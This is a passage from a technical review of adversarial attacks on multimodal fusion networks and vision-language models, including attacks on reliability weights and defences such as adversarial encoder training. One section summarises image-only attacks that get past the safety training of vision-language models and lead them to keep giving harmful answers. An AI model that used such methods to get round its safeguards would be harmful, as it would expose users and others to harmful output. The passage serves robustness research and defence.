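| Dataset and attacked stream | Attacked stream alone | Joint network | Clean stream alone |
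|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC, sound | 0.00 | 51.92 | 81.73 |
| MIT-MUSIC, image | 11.54 | 45.19 | 59.62 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, sound | 1.87 | 36.40 | 66.08 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, image | 18.72 | 26.35 | 35.99 |
| AVE, sound | 1.24 | 40.55 | 65.17 |
| AVE, image | 17.66 | 24.88 | 29.85 |

If a designer expects attacks on the sound and trusts the image, the useful comparison is between the joint network and an image-only one. On MIT-MUSIC, the joint network is 6.73 points more accurate than the image-only network on clean clips, but 68.27 points less accurate when PGD attacks the sound. Including sound therefore improves overall accuracy only if fewer than about 9% of clips are attacked. Under the one-step attack, the limit is about 18%.

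If the attacker can choose either stream, the image-only network's input is no longer safe. Under the one-step attack, accuracy in the worse case is 45.19% for the joint network, 11.54% for the image-only network and zero for the sound-only network. But the joint network's lead depends on the attack being weak, because PGD on the image cuts its accuracy to 1.92%, which leaves room for almost no lead over the other two.

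Training can bring a joint network closer to the oracle of earlier sections, a network given only the clean stream. Under the one-step attack on MIT-MUSIC, Tian and Xu's full defence reduced the joint network's shortfall against the oracle from 29.8 points to 8.7 when the sound was attacked, and from 14.4 to 5.8 when the image was attacked.

When random noise corrupts one stream, a system that uses both may even outperform one that uses only the clean stream. As Razlighi and colleagues point out, "pat", "bat" and "mat" look much the same on the lips, and even a faint sound may distinguish them. Hussain and colleagues' main results compare attacked clips only with clean ones. Testing VideoLLAMA2 on the same clips with the sound muted would show how much of the drop in performance came from misleading sound and how much from the lack of useful sound.

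## Whether learned reliability weights survive an attacker who targets them

Many fusion networks estimate how reliable each stream is for the current input and weight it accordingly. When the estimate is right, a damaged stream has little influence, and the network needs no separate step to exclude or repair it. But the network computes the estimate from data that an attacker can alter. If the altered stream looks reliable, it has more influence than it would have in a plain average.

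### How networks compute the weights

A gate is a small network $G$ that turns the branches' features into one weight per stream. In a common form,

$$w = \mathrm{softmax}\big(G(z_1, \dots, z_k)\big), \qquad z_{\text{out}} = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

The softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to 1. Attention instead compares a query vector $q$ with a key vector $\kappa_i$ of length $d$, computed from each stream's features:

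$$w_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top \kappa_i / \sqrt d)}{\sum_j \exp(q^\top \kappa_j / \sqrt d)}.$$

In inverse-uncertainty weighting, each branch outputs a prediction $p_i$ and an uncertainty $u_i$, and the fused prediction is

$$p = \frac{\sum_i p_i / u_i}{\sum_i 1 / u_i}.$$

Palo, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence*, add a gate to this scheme. Each branch outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$ for every feature, and a small network computes a reliability $r_m$ between 0 and 1 from them. The fused feature is

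$$\mu = \frac{\sum_m r_m \mu_m / \sigma_m^2}{1 + \sum_m r_m / \sigma_m^2}.$$

Evidential networks output an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes. With $S = K + \sum_k e_k$, the belief in class $k$ is $b_k = e_k / S$ and the uncertainty is $u = K / S$, so beliefs and uncertainty sum to 1. *Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2021) combines such outputs with Dempster's rule, from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. For two streams,

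$$b_k = \frac{b_k^1 b_k^2 + b_k^1 u^2 + b_k^2 u^1}{1 - c}, \qquad u = \frac{u^1 u^2}{1 - c}.$$

The conflict $c$ is the sum of the products $b_i^1 b_j^2$ over all pairs of different classes. A stream with no evidence has $u = 1$ and leaves the other stream's output unchanged.

### Results under random damage

Evidential fusion can work well when the damage is random. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (Usama and Jung, 2026) tested it on IEMOCAP, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions. The network classifies four emotions from sound and text. One test added heavy Gaussian noise to the sound features, and another removed the sound. The table gives accuracy in percent.

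| Sound | Attention fusion | Evidential fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80.3 | 84.3 |
| Heavy noise | 45.3 | 71.2 |
| Missing | 56.4 | 71.2 |

Attention fusion did worse with noisy sound than with no sound. Evidential fusion scored the same in both cases, as expected if noise produces almost no evidence.

Palo and colleagues found less consistent behaviour in a network that detects an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG) and laboratory tests. They damaged one stream at a time with corruptions not used in training. The table gives the average reliability $r_m$ of the damaged stream.

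| Damaged stream | Clean | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 0.366 | 0.304 | 0.196 | 0.107 |
| ECG | 0.447 | 0.396 | 0.357 | 0.513 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.554 | 0.560 | 0.565 | 0.570 |

The reliability of the laboratory tests fell as intended. The ECG's reliability fell at first, then rose above its clean level under the heaviest noise. Its estimated variance also fell, so its average effective weight, $r_m / \sigma_m^2$, nearly doubled, from 0.123 to 0.230. The network's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above one without it, fell from 0.758 to 0.745. The X-ray's weight did not change, but this did little harm because the damage to the X-ray barely affected the results.

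Palo and colleagues point out that their network can remove a missing stream exactly by leaving it out of the sums, but that it must first detect a corrupted one. On a second task, predicting death within 48 hours, their method had the highest average AUROC with missing streams (0.798, against 0.783 for the next-best method) and the second highest with corrupted streams (0.856, against 0.859 for the best method).

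Even when no stream is damaged, uncertainties from different branches may not be comparable. *Enhancing Testing Time Robustness for Trusted Multi View Classification in the Wild* (2025) points out that their size depends heavily on each stream's data and on how well training has fitted each branch. A branch can therefore get a high weight simply because it is overconfident.

### A weighting example

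Suppose the lidar branch assigns a probability of 0.9 to a car, with an uncertainty of 0.1. The table shows how inverse-uncertainty weighting handles a noisy camera and an attacked one.

| Camera | Car probability | Uncertainty | Camera's share of weight | Fused | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17% | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Attacked | 0.01 | 0.01 | 91% | 0.09 | 0.455 |

The weighting helps against noise, but under attack it does worse than the plain average. Adding a stereo depth map that matches the lidar would raise the plain average to 0.60, which is enough to detect the car, but the weighted result would still be only 0.16.

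Dempster's rule has the same weakness. If two streams each support only one class, and those classes differ, the ratio of the fused beliefs equals the ratio of the streams' evidence. For example, a lidar with 18 units of evidence for a car has an uncertainty of 0.1, and an attacked camera with 198 units against a car has an uncertainty of 0.01. The fused belief is 0.08 for a car and 0.91 against. The fused uncertainty is 0.009, lower than that of either stream, even though the two contradict each other.

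However, the conflict is 0.89, so a system that monitors it could raise an alarm. Usama and Jung found that reviewing the 20% of test cases with the most conflict caught 80% of the errors on IEMOCAP. Like other comparisons of two streams, conflict doesn't show which stream is false.

Yager's rule, an alternative to Dempster's, adds the conflicting belief to the uncertainty instead of dividing it out. In the example, it gives an uncertainty of 0.89, which correctly indicates that the answer is unreliable. On clean IEMOCAP data, it scored 82.1%, compared with 84.3% for Dempster's rule, so using it may reduce accuracy somewhat.

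### Why a gate is itself a target

With two streams and weights that sum to 1, the fused prediction is $p = p_L + w_C\,(p_C - p_L)$, where $L$ is the lidar and $C$ the camera. If each prediction depends only on its own stream, a small change to the camera image $x_C$ changes the result by

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_C} = w_C \frac{\partial p_C}{\partial x_C} + (p_C - p_L)\,\frac{\partial w_C}{\partial x_C}.$$

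The term with $\partial p_C$ is the effect of changing the camera's prediction, and the term with $\partial w_C$ is the effect of changing its weight. PGD follows their sum automatically, because the gate is differentiable and takes the attacked features as input. As the camera's prediction moves away from the lidar's, raising the camera's weight becomes more effective.

Palo and colleagues prove that a stream's influence on the fused features shrinks to zero as its reliability does. They note that the proof holds the reliability fixed, so it doesn't account for the attack's effect on the gate. In their network, an attacker who controls a stream also controls everything the gate uses to compute that stream's reliability.

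Training on random noise doesn't prepare a gate for an attacker who targets it. Noise tends to move features away from every class, which a branch can learn to treat as a lack of evidence. An attacker looks for features that strongly indicate the wrong class, and the gate may mistake these for features from a clear image.

### Published attacks on uncertainty and weights

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), an early paper on evidential networks, reported clearly greater robustness to attacks on two image benchmarks. Later tests were much less favourable. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) applied PGD to an evidential network on CIFAR10, limiting the total size of the change to 0.5. They scored, out of 100, how well the network's certainty could be used to identify its correct predictions.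 The score fell from 97.9 to 10.2, although the attack was designed only to change the predicted class. Part of this fall occurred because the score drops as correct predictions become rarer. But using the network's uncertainty to distinguish attacked images from clean ones also worked no better than guessing, scoring 46.3 on that task.

Other attacks target the uncertainty directly. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) defines an overconfidence attack as the change $\delta$ within the budget that minimizes the estimated uncertainty $\mathcal{U}(x + \delta)$, and an underconfidence attack as the change that maximizes it. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, severely damaged several popular uncertainty estimates without changing any prediction, using smaller perturbations than standard attacks. Obadinma,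 Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, did similar damage to confidence scores with few queries to the network.

These attacks change only the uncertainty estimate in a classifier with one input, but they can also change the answer in a fusion network that weights streams by certainty. An underconfidence attack can also help the attacker by making the network discard a stream that carries information the other streams lack, such as the colour of a traffic light. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) points out that an attacker can raise uncertainty without knowing the correct answer.

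*Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about fusion. They tested eight methods that weight streams by evidence, uncertainty or confidence, and attacked one randomly chosen stream with ten-step PGD. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of these methods on two datasets, PIE (face photographs) and Fashion (clothing pictures). TMC is the method from *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, and ETMC is its extension in *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (2022).

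| Method | PIE, clean | PIE, attacked | Fashion, clean | Fashion, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMC | 91.9 | 17.8 | 95.4 | 31.3 |
| ETMC | 93.8 | 40.3 | 96.2 | 74.9 |
| ECML | 93.7 | 41.6 | 95.2 | 18.3 |
| TMNR | 89.7 | 73.7 | 94.3 | 42.6 |
| QMF | 88.8 | 18.8 | 98.8 | 15.6 |
| PDF | 90.9 | 11.3 | 98.9 | 15.3 |

ECML's estimated uncertainty on PIE fell under attack, when it should have risen. Scores under attack varied widely between runs on PIE, with standard deviations of up to 19 points, but by 3 points or less on Fashion. Most of the streams in these datasets are different sets of features from the same picture, so the results may not apply exactly to separate sensors.

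Attention weights are vulnerable too, as Hussain and colleagues' sound-only attacks on VideoLLAMA2 showed.

### Training the weights against attacks

Adversarial training, the obvious defence, has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues trained their gated baseline on attacked inputs, and it still did much worse than the odd-one-out weights on every attacked stream in the car task. Wang, Duan and colleagues adversarially trained four of their comparison methods on six datasets. Accuracy under attack rose in 17 of the 24 cases, but the effect was erratic. ECML's accuracy rose from 18.3% to 90.7% on Fashion and fell from 41.6% to 7.5% on PIE.

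Their own method, RDML, did better, with 89.0% on PIE and 91.2% on Fashion under attack. It trains an evidence network on attacked streams, uses it to separate clean features from attacked ones, tries to repair the attacked ones, and weights what remains. The weights contributed little, since accuracy on PIE was still 87.8% without them. Without the pretrained evidence network, it fell to 51.6%. The separation step uses random noise and a nearly all-or-nothing mask, both of which can give PGD poor gradients, so the method needs stronger tests.

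In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) train an image classifier's uncertainty estimate to resist attacks. The classifier outputs a vector of evidence $e$, and training penalizes any difference between $\log(e + 1)$ on a clean image and on its attacked version. If an attack moves no entry of $\log(e + 1)$ by more than $\rho$, it can change the uncertainty by at most a factor of $\exp(\rho)$. An attack that cuts the uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.01 must therefore move at least one entry by at least 2.3. The training makes large shifts less likely but doesn't rule them out.

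On CIFAR10, the average of accuracy on clean images and accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.5% with the penalty and 20.1% without it. Generating the training attacks against the class label instead of the evidence worked about as well (71.3%), so the penalty mattered more than the target of the attacks. Sournac and colleagues also found that several standard forms of adversarial training improve accuracy under attack but make uncertainty a worse predictor of errors, so a designer can't assume that an adversarially trained branch will supply good weights. Their experiments used single images, so whether this training helps fusion is untested.

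Kopetzki and colleagues measured how often a network could provably tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones despite small changes to the images. At one noise setting, an adversarially trained evidential network managed this for 97% of unfamiliar images but 29% of familiar ones. At another, it did so for 8% of unfamiliar images and 84% of familiar ones. A gate has a similar problem, because it must reduce the weight of bad streams without discarding good ones.

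### Capping the weights

Capping each stream's share of the weight limits what an attacker can gain from a compromised gate. In the example with two depth maps at 0.9 and an attacked camera at 0.01, the fused probability stays above 0.5 if the camera's share is below about 45%. With only two streams, both can't be capped at that level, because one of them must have at least half the weight. Caps also make fusion worse when only one stream is working. If fog blinds two of three sensors and no share can exceed 40%, the blinded sensors still have at least 60% of the weight.

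A cap on evidence must also be tight enough to protect the fused output. Usama and Jung limit each stream's total evidence to 1,000, about ten times the amount they observed. They use this cap to bound how much a change in the evidence can change the fused output, and they describe the fusion as robust to adversarial perturbations. But for four streams and seven classes, the bound allows the fusion step to magnify a change in the evidence by a factor of about 400 million. The bound also doesn't limit how much an attack on the input can change the evidence.

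Under Dempster's rule, an attacked stream with 1,000 units of evidence outweighs a clean one with 100 by ten to one. A cap of 100 units would give them equal weight. Usama and Jung tested noise and missing streams, so their experiments don't show how the cap performs under attack.

### Computing weights from the other streams

Computing each stream's weight only from the other streams doesn't stop an attack on the camera from raising the camera's weight if there are only two streams and the weights must sum to 1. The attacker can lower the lidar's weight, which raises the camera's. For example, weighting each stream by the other's uncertainty gives the lidar 0.01 and the camera 0.1, which normalize to the same shares as before.

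A designer could avoid this by computing the camera's share of the weight from the lidar's uncertainty, $u_L$, alone. If that share is $u_L / (u_L + 0.5)$, where 0.5 is a typical camera uncertainty, the camera gets 17% and the fused probability is 0.75 despite the attack. But if an attacker makes the lidar confidently wrong, its wrong prediction gets almost all the weight. This scheme protects the network only if the designer knows in advance which stream to trust.

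A reliability weight computed without the camera image can't respond to damage in that image. It can still reduce the camera's influence when the other streams already give confident predictions, but a gate can detect a false image only if it takes the image as input, which gives the attacker some influence over the weight. The odd-one-out network compares all the streams, which makes a convincing false input harder to construct, but its inputs also include the attacked features.

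### A decisive test

A suitable attack on stream $i$ would resemble the joint attack proposed earlier for the odd-one-out network, but would reward a high weight for the attacked stream. It would maximize

$$L\big(f(x_i + \delta,\, x_{-i}),\, y\big) + \lambda \log w_i(x_i + \delta,\, x_{-i})$$

for several values of $\lambda$, with many steps and random restarts. As in the earlier attack, the second term helps keep PGD from stalling, here when the gate has reduced the attacked stream's weight to almost zero. With softmax weights, the logarithm still indicates how to raise the weight again.

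The experimenters should run the same attack with equal weights and compare both results with the oracle. They should also compute the weights from clean inputs while feeding the attacked input to its branch, to measure how much of the damage comes from the gate. Learned weights would survive the test if the network stayed close to the oracle under every attack. If the network did worse than with equal weights, the gate would be adding to the damage. No published experiment on separate sensors appears to include all of these comparisons.

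## Whether a clean text input protects vision-language models

Most attacks on vision-language models change only the image and leave the text clean. The clean text may be able to correct the false image, as the clean depth maps can in the car detector, but this depends on what the text contains.

### Questions, descriptions and class names

A question such as "What colour is the traffic light?" tells the model what to look for but not what is there. Suppose the light is red in scene A and green in scene B. An attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the picture of A until the image encoder $g$ produces the same features as it does for B. With the same question $q$ in both cases, the output is also the same:

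$$h(g(x_A + \delta),\, q) = h(g(x_B),\, q).$$

A model that correctly answers "green" for B therefore also answers "green" for A. Retraining the layers after the encoder cannot fix this, because the question fits both scenes equally well. Some questions do contain a hint. For example, "Why is the cow lying down?" reveals that there is a cow, and a model can guess that the cow is resting without using the image.

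A separate description of the scene, such as "a red light above a wet road", is redundant evidence because it would change if the scene were different. The model can compare the description with the image, but if they contradict each other, it also needs a reason to trust the text over the image.

A list of class names is the same for every image, so it carries no evidence about what a particular image shows. It does restrict the possible answers, so an attack that makes a sheep look like a cloud to the model cannot produce the answer "cloud" if the list contains only animals.

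### How an image change reaches the output

CLIP, the best-known matching model, has one encoder for images and another for text. To classify a photograph, it compares the image features $\phi(x)$ with the text features $t_k$ of phrases such as "a photo of a sheep", and turns the cosine similarities into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\cos(\phi(x), t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(\phi(x), t_j)/\tau)}.$$

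The constant $\tau$ is small, so slight differences in similarity change the odds greatly. With $\tau = 0.01$, similarities of 0.28 for "sheep" and 0.22 for "dog" give odds of about 400 to 1 for "sheep". If an attack lowers the similarity for "sheep" to 0.20, the odds become about 7 to 1 for "dog", although the text features are unchanged.

Other models, such as the openly available LLaVA, use an image encoder to feed a language model. The encoder, often CLIP's, turns the picture into a series of vectors. A projection layer converts these into the form in which the language model represents words, and the language model processes them together with the question. Training minimizes

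$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x,\, q),$$

where $y_t$ is the next piece of the correct answer. An attacker raises the same loss by changing only the image $x$.

The image encoder is the main weak point. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) computed attacks using only the image encoder. Under these attacks, captions from InstructBLIP with a 13-billion-parameter language model retrieved a correct human caption 1.9% of the time, down from 37.8%.

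A larger language model does not reliably help either. Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, compared versions of LLaVA with 7 and 13 billion parameters under Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range, the larger version answered questions better on three of four datasets but wrote worse captions on both caption datasets.

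Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that attacks transfer between models mainly when their image encoders are related. They trained LLaVA with several encoders and the same language model. Adversarial images that ruined the CLIP version's captions barely affected versions with unrelated encoders.

### Image-only attacks on safety training

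Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but an altered image can defeat this training. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reviews several demonstrations from 2023. In one, by Shayegani and others, a single image worked with several requests, and the model kept giving harmful answers to later requests. In *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the added risk to the way inputs depend on each other, which lets an attacker use one input to manipulate how the model handles another.

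Clean text offers no protection here, since the text may be the harmful request. Malik and colleagues found that robust image encoders substantially reduced toxic output at every attack strength they tested, even though the models had not been trained against this kind of attack. These encoders cannot stop attacks that work through the text alone.

### Descriptions that give away the answer

Cui and colleagues tested whether added text restores accuracy. They asked models to name the main object in photographs from COCO, a set of everyday scenes, then added a one-sentence description of the correct class to the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent under the Auto-PGD attack. The strong version could change each pixel by 20% of its range, which is easy to see.

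| Model | Clean, no description | Attack at 8/255, without → with description | Strong attack, without → with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 87.5 | 52.1 → 72.6 | 8.1 → 37.7 |
| BLIP2 | 86.5 | 31.4 → 87.3 | 2.4 → 98.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 89.9 | 22.4 → 68.7 | 2.2 → 89.2 |

These gains are large, but the description contains the answer. BLIP2 and InstructBLIP even scored higher under the strong attack than under the weaker one, and Cui and colleagues suggest that both models were copying the text without using the ruined image. Copying works when the text is reliable but would fail if the text were false, and experiments with swapped content have found that models already tend to rely too heavily on text.

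In practice nobody knows the correct description in advance. Cui and colleagues therefore asked LLaVA a separate yes-or-no question for each of 20 candidate classes, with a matching description, and chose the class with the highest confidence. Accuracy on COCO under ordinary PGD rose from 48.3% to 65.3%. Part of this gain comes from the shorter list of answers, because accuracy on clean images also rose, from 87.5% to 98.4%. The attack still removed 34% of clean-image accuracy, compared with 45% before.

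LLaVA's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school questions with pictures, fell only from 71.6% to 69.8% under attack. Cui and colleagues point out that the text of these questions is often enough to find the answer.

LLaVA also lost relatively little accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photographs, falling from 78.4% to 67.4%, but the attack targeted the main object in each image and many questions were about something else. Malik and colleagues attacked the answer to each question directly, with the same limit of 8/255, and accuracy fell from 75.5% to 26.3%. A stronger version, which tried several correct answers as targets and ran again on images where the model still answered correctly, reduced accuracy to zero. This is lower than a model would score by ignoring the image, since it could still guess some yes-or-no answers correctly.

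### Chest X-rays with written reports

Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* that combining X-rays with text makes a network more robust than using either alone. They trained networks to classify 3,999 cases from Indiana University as normal or abnormal. Each case had a frontal X-ray, a side X-ray and a written report.

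They combined the inputs in three ways. Early fusion joined the features of the images and the text and trained everything together. Late fusion trained separate image and text classifiers, froze them, and then trained a final layer to weight their outputs. The third method added the two classifiers' scores. The table gives the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, on a scale of 0 to 100.

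| Attack | Early fusion | Late fusion | Added scores | Attacked input alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 93.7 | 91.9 | – |
| X-rays, one step, budget 0.03 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 84.5 | 49.3 |
| X-rays, PGD, budget 0.03 | 90.5 | 92.3 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
| X-rays, one step, budget 0.2 | 83.5 | 79.1 | 48.0 | 0.0 |
| X-rays, PGD, budget 0.2 | 18.7 | 83.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Text, words replaced by synonyms | 49.6 | 33.0 | 57.2 | 37.3 |
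| Text, half the words deleted | 79.9 | 79.7 | 80.7 | 81.1 |

Early and late fusion remained accurate under smaller-budget attacks that reduced the image classifier's score to zero. The clean text clearly helped, but it included the radiologist's findings and overall impression, which come close to stating the diagnosis. A network could score well by using the report and largely ignoring the X-rays. When the text was attacked, late fusion did slightly worse than the text classifier alone, even though it had two clean X-rays, which fits this explanation.

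The comparison lacks the text classifier's score on clean reports. If that score were also about 93, adding X-rays would have brought no benefit. Such a system would also be of limited use, because the findings exist only after a radiologist has examined the images.

Another reason for caution is that late fusion scored higher under ten-step PGD than under a one-step attack with the same budget of 0.2. A multi-step attack should do at least as much damage, so PGD probably failed to find the most harmful change. The F1 score can also hide a failure. About 64% of the cases are abnormal, so if "abnormal" is the positive class, a network that always answers "abnormal" scores about 78.

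The network that added the scores received the same clean reports, but PGD at the smaller budget still cut its score to 14.7. Redundant text therefore protects a model only if the fusion step limits how much a false image score can outweigh the text.

### A clean copy of the same picture

Bhagwatkar and colleagues gave LLaVA two image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, and attacked only the image sent to DINOv2. CLIP received the original, so the clean input still held all the information in the image. The attack lowered the model's score on COCO captions from 113.8 to 6.0 on CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with captions written by people and can exceed 100. A model with only the CLIP encoder scored 119.0 on clean images, so adding DINOv2 had made the system far easier to attack.

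This attack corrupts only one input and leaves the model a perfect backup, but ordinary training did not teach the model to use it. A good written description would contain less information than the original picture, so there is little reason to expect an ordinarily trained model to do better with a description as its backup.

Adding a robust encoder to a fragile one did not help much. Malik and colleagues combined CLIP with AdvXL-G, an encoder trained on attacked images, and gave both encoders the same attacked images. The combination scored 10.9 on COCO, compared with 75.6 for AdvXL-G alone and 8.4 for CLIP alone.

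### Rewording the prompt

Some defences change the text without adding any evidence about the scene. Bhagwatkar and colleagues added a warning that the image might have been altered, and LLaVA's caption score under Auto-PGD rose from 12.5 to 91.5. A string of random characters raised it slightly more, to 94.6. Random characters contain no information about the picture, so the gain cannot have come from the meaning of the text.

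One proposed explanation is that an odd prompt makes the model attend more closely to its inputs. A simpler explanation is that the attack depended on the original prompt. If the attacker computes the image change for one exact wording, different wording can disrupt its effect. The model can then write a good caption only if the image features still contain enough information about the scene. An attacker who expects the prompt to change can account for that when computing the image change.

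*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) develops this approach further. It rephrases the question, splits it into simpler ones, and combines the answers, without retraining the model. The paper reports consistent gains against several kinds of image attack. However, the answers still come from the same attacked image, so combining them helps only if the attack fails for enough of the wordings.

Later evidence suggests that stronger attacks still work when the prompt is reworded. Malik and colleagues repeated the tests with warnings and random text under their stronger attack and found only marginal gains for LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* reports that, in tests covering 12 languages, images optimized for prompts in one language still caused failures with prompts in other languages.

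### Hardening the image encoder

Adversarial training of the image encoder targets the weak point directly. An early version, TeCoA, which Mao and others introduced in 2022, is supervised. It attacks labelled photographs and trains CLIP's image encoder to match each one to its correct class name $y$:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log p_y(x + \delta)\Big].$$

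This ties the encoder to the class names in the training data, but a language model also needs details such as colour, position and lettering. FARE, the method in *Robust CLIP* (2024), avoids labels. It trains the new encoder to give an attacked image the same features that the original encoder $\phi_0$ gives the clean one:

$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi(x + \delta) - \phi_0(x)\|_2^2\Big].$$

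Because the features of clean images change little, engineers can put the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the language model. *Sim-CLIP* (2024) is also unsupervised, but it increases the cosine similarity between the features of clean and attacked versions of an image.

Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to the original CLIP features limits how robust an encoder can become. They tested AdvXL encoders, which lack this restriction and were trained adversarially from the start on web-scale collections of images with text. Some AdvXL encoders, but not the versions called AdvXLCLIP, then received further adversarial training on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

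The table gives averages over two caption datasets (CIDEr) and four question datasets (accuracy in percent), with 500 images from each. The attack is the stronger version of Auto-PGD at 8/255.

| Encoder | Adversarial training data | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 100.34 | 1.09 | 54.55 | 0.00 |
| Sim-CLIP | ImageNet | 85.63 | 11.18 | 46.37 | 13.12 |
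| FARE | ImageNet | 87.56 | 13.03 | 48.54 | 14.19 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 54.33 | 7.26 | 36.60 | 10.12 |
| AdvXL-G | Web images with text, then ImageNet | 85.71 | 34.39 | 45.81 | 22.40 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web images with text | 96.10 | 41.57 | 51.86 | 25.92 |

AdvXLCLIP-L beat FARE by 28.5 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points under attack, and also did better on clean images. It is the same size as the CLIP encoder, so size does not explain its advantage. The attack still halved its question-answering accuracy.

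Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training with text is critical and that training on images alone is not enough, even at scale. Their comparison supports only part of this, because the encoders trained without text had also seen far less data, so it can't separate the effect of text from the effect of scale. A fairer comparison is between two AdvXL encoders of the same size. The one without the final ImageNet stage had an average caption score of 44.2 under attack, compared with 32.9 for the one with it. Training on class labels in that stage apparently removed some of what the language model needed.

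They also offer a quick way to choose an encoder before training a complete model. They fit a linear map from each robust encoder's features to CLIP's, then measure how well the mapped features match attacked images to class names. The AdvXL encoders did best on this test too.

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses descriptions of images to guide adversarial training of CLIP's image encoder. Text that described an object's properties as well as its name made the encoder more robust, without the usual loss of accuracy on clean images. Because the text improves the encoder during training, the encoder does not need a clean description with each new image to keep this benefit.

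### Random changes to the image

Another defence keeps the fragile encoder but adds random noise to each image before encoding. Malik and colleagues found that this raised the scores of LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder under attack from near zero to levels comparable with those of robust models, with little effect on its scores for clean images.

The noise seems to work by disrupting the attack's finely tuned changes to the image. As the noise increased, the cosine similarity between the features of an attacked image and its clean original rose from 0.53 to 0.71. With the robust encoder, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, which left little room for improvement.

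They call this a black-box defence, although their attacker has the model's weights and gradients and lacks only knowledge of what happens to the image beforehand. They also tested an attacker who knows about the noise and looks for a change that works on average over $m$ random draws $n_j$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac1m \sum_{j=1}^{m} L\big(f(x + \delta + n_j,\, q),\, y\big).$$

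The noise defence still gave a substantial benefit against a partly adaptive attack, but Malik and colleagues state that this benefit does not extend to fully adaptive white-box attackers. The result of an averaged attack also depends on how many draws and steps it uses, so noise should not count as a secure defence.

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) found that mild geometric changes to the image, such as random resizing, padding and rotation, gave only limited protection against its attack.

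### Text or a sturdier image branch

End-to-end adversarial training may let the language model compensate for an adversarial image. Malik and colleagues attacked each training image through the full model, using three PGD steps at 4/255. They updated the projection layer and the language model but kept the image encoder fixed.

With the ordinary CLIP encoder, this failed. Average caption scores on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, question-answering accuracy fell from 54.6% to 36.6%, and both stayed at zero under the stronger attack, even though the prompts were clean throughout. This fits the argument about the two traffic lights, because no later layer can recover a scene that the encoder has confused with another. The experiment does not show whether training the CLIP encoder as well would have changed the result.

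The same training helped a little with AdvXLCLIP-L. Under the stronger attack, the average caption score rose from 41.6 to 43.5 CIDEr points, and accuracy on questions rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. The gain on questions appeared in all four datasets, so it is more convincing than the gain on captions, which is small for a test on 500 images per dataset. Scores on clean images fell by 4.0 points for captions and 2.4 for questions. Updating the robust encoder during this training made it less robust, and the caption score under attack fell to 35.1.

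Most of the improvement came from a more robust image branch. With the questions and language model unchanged, replacing CLIP with AdvXLCLIP-L added 25.9 points on attacked questions, about six times the later gain from adversarial training of the language side. Rewording the prompt added little under the same attack.

A separate, truthful description could still protect a model in principle. The experiments with added descriptions and with radiology reports both used text that nearly contained the answer, and neither used an attack strong enough to show whether the text protects the model. A better test would pair each image with an independently written caption that leaves some questions about the image unanswered, attack the complete model, and compare its results with those of the same model given only the text.

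## How much information the inputs share and how many must be clean

A clean caption can protect a vision-language model from a corrupted image only to the extent that the caption contains the answer. Every defence against a corrupted stream is similarly limited by how much information the streams share and how many of them are clean.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010) introduced partial information decomposition in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. It divides what two streams reveal about an answer $Y$ into four parts. Redundant information $R$ is available from either stream. Unique information, $U_1$ or $U_2$, is available from only one of them, and synergistic information $S$ only from the two together. The parts add up as follows:

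$$I(Y; X_1, X_2) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S,$$
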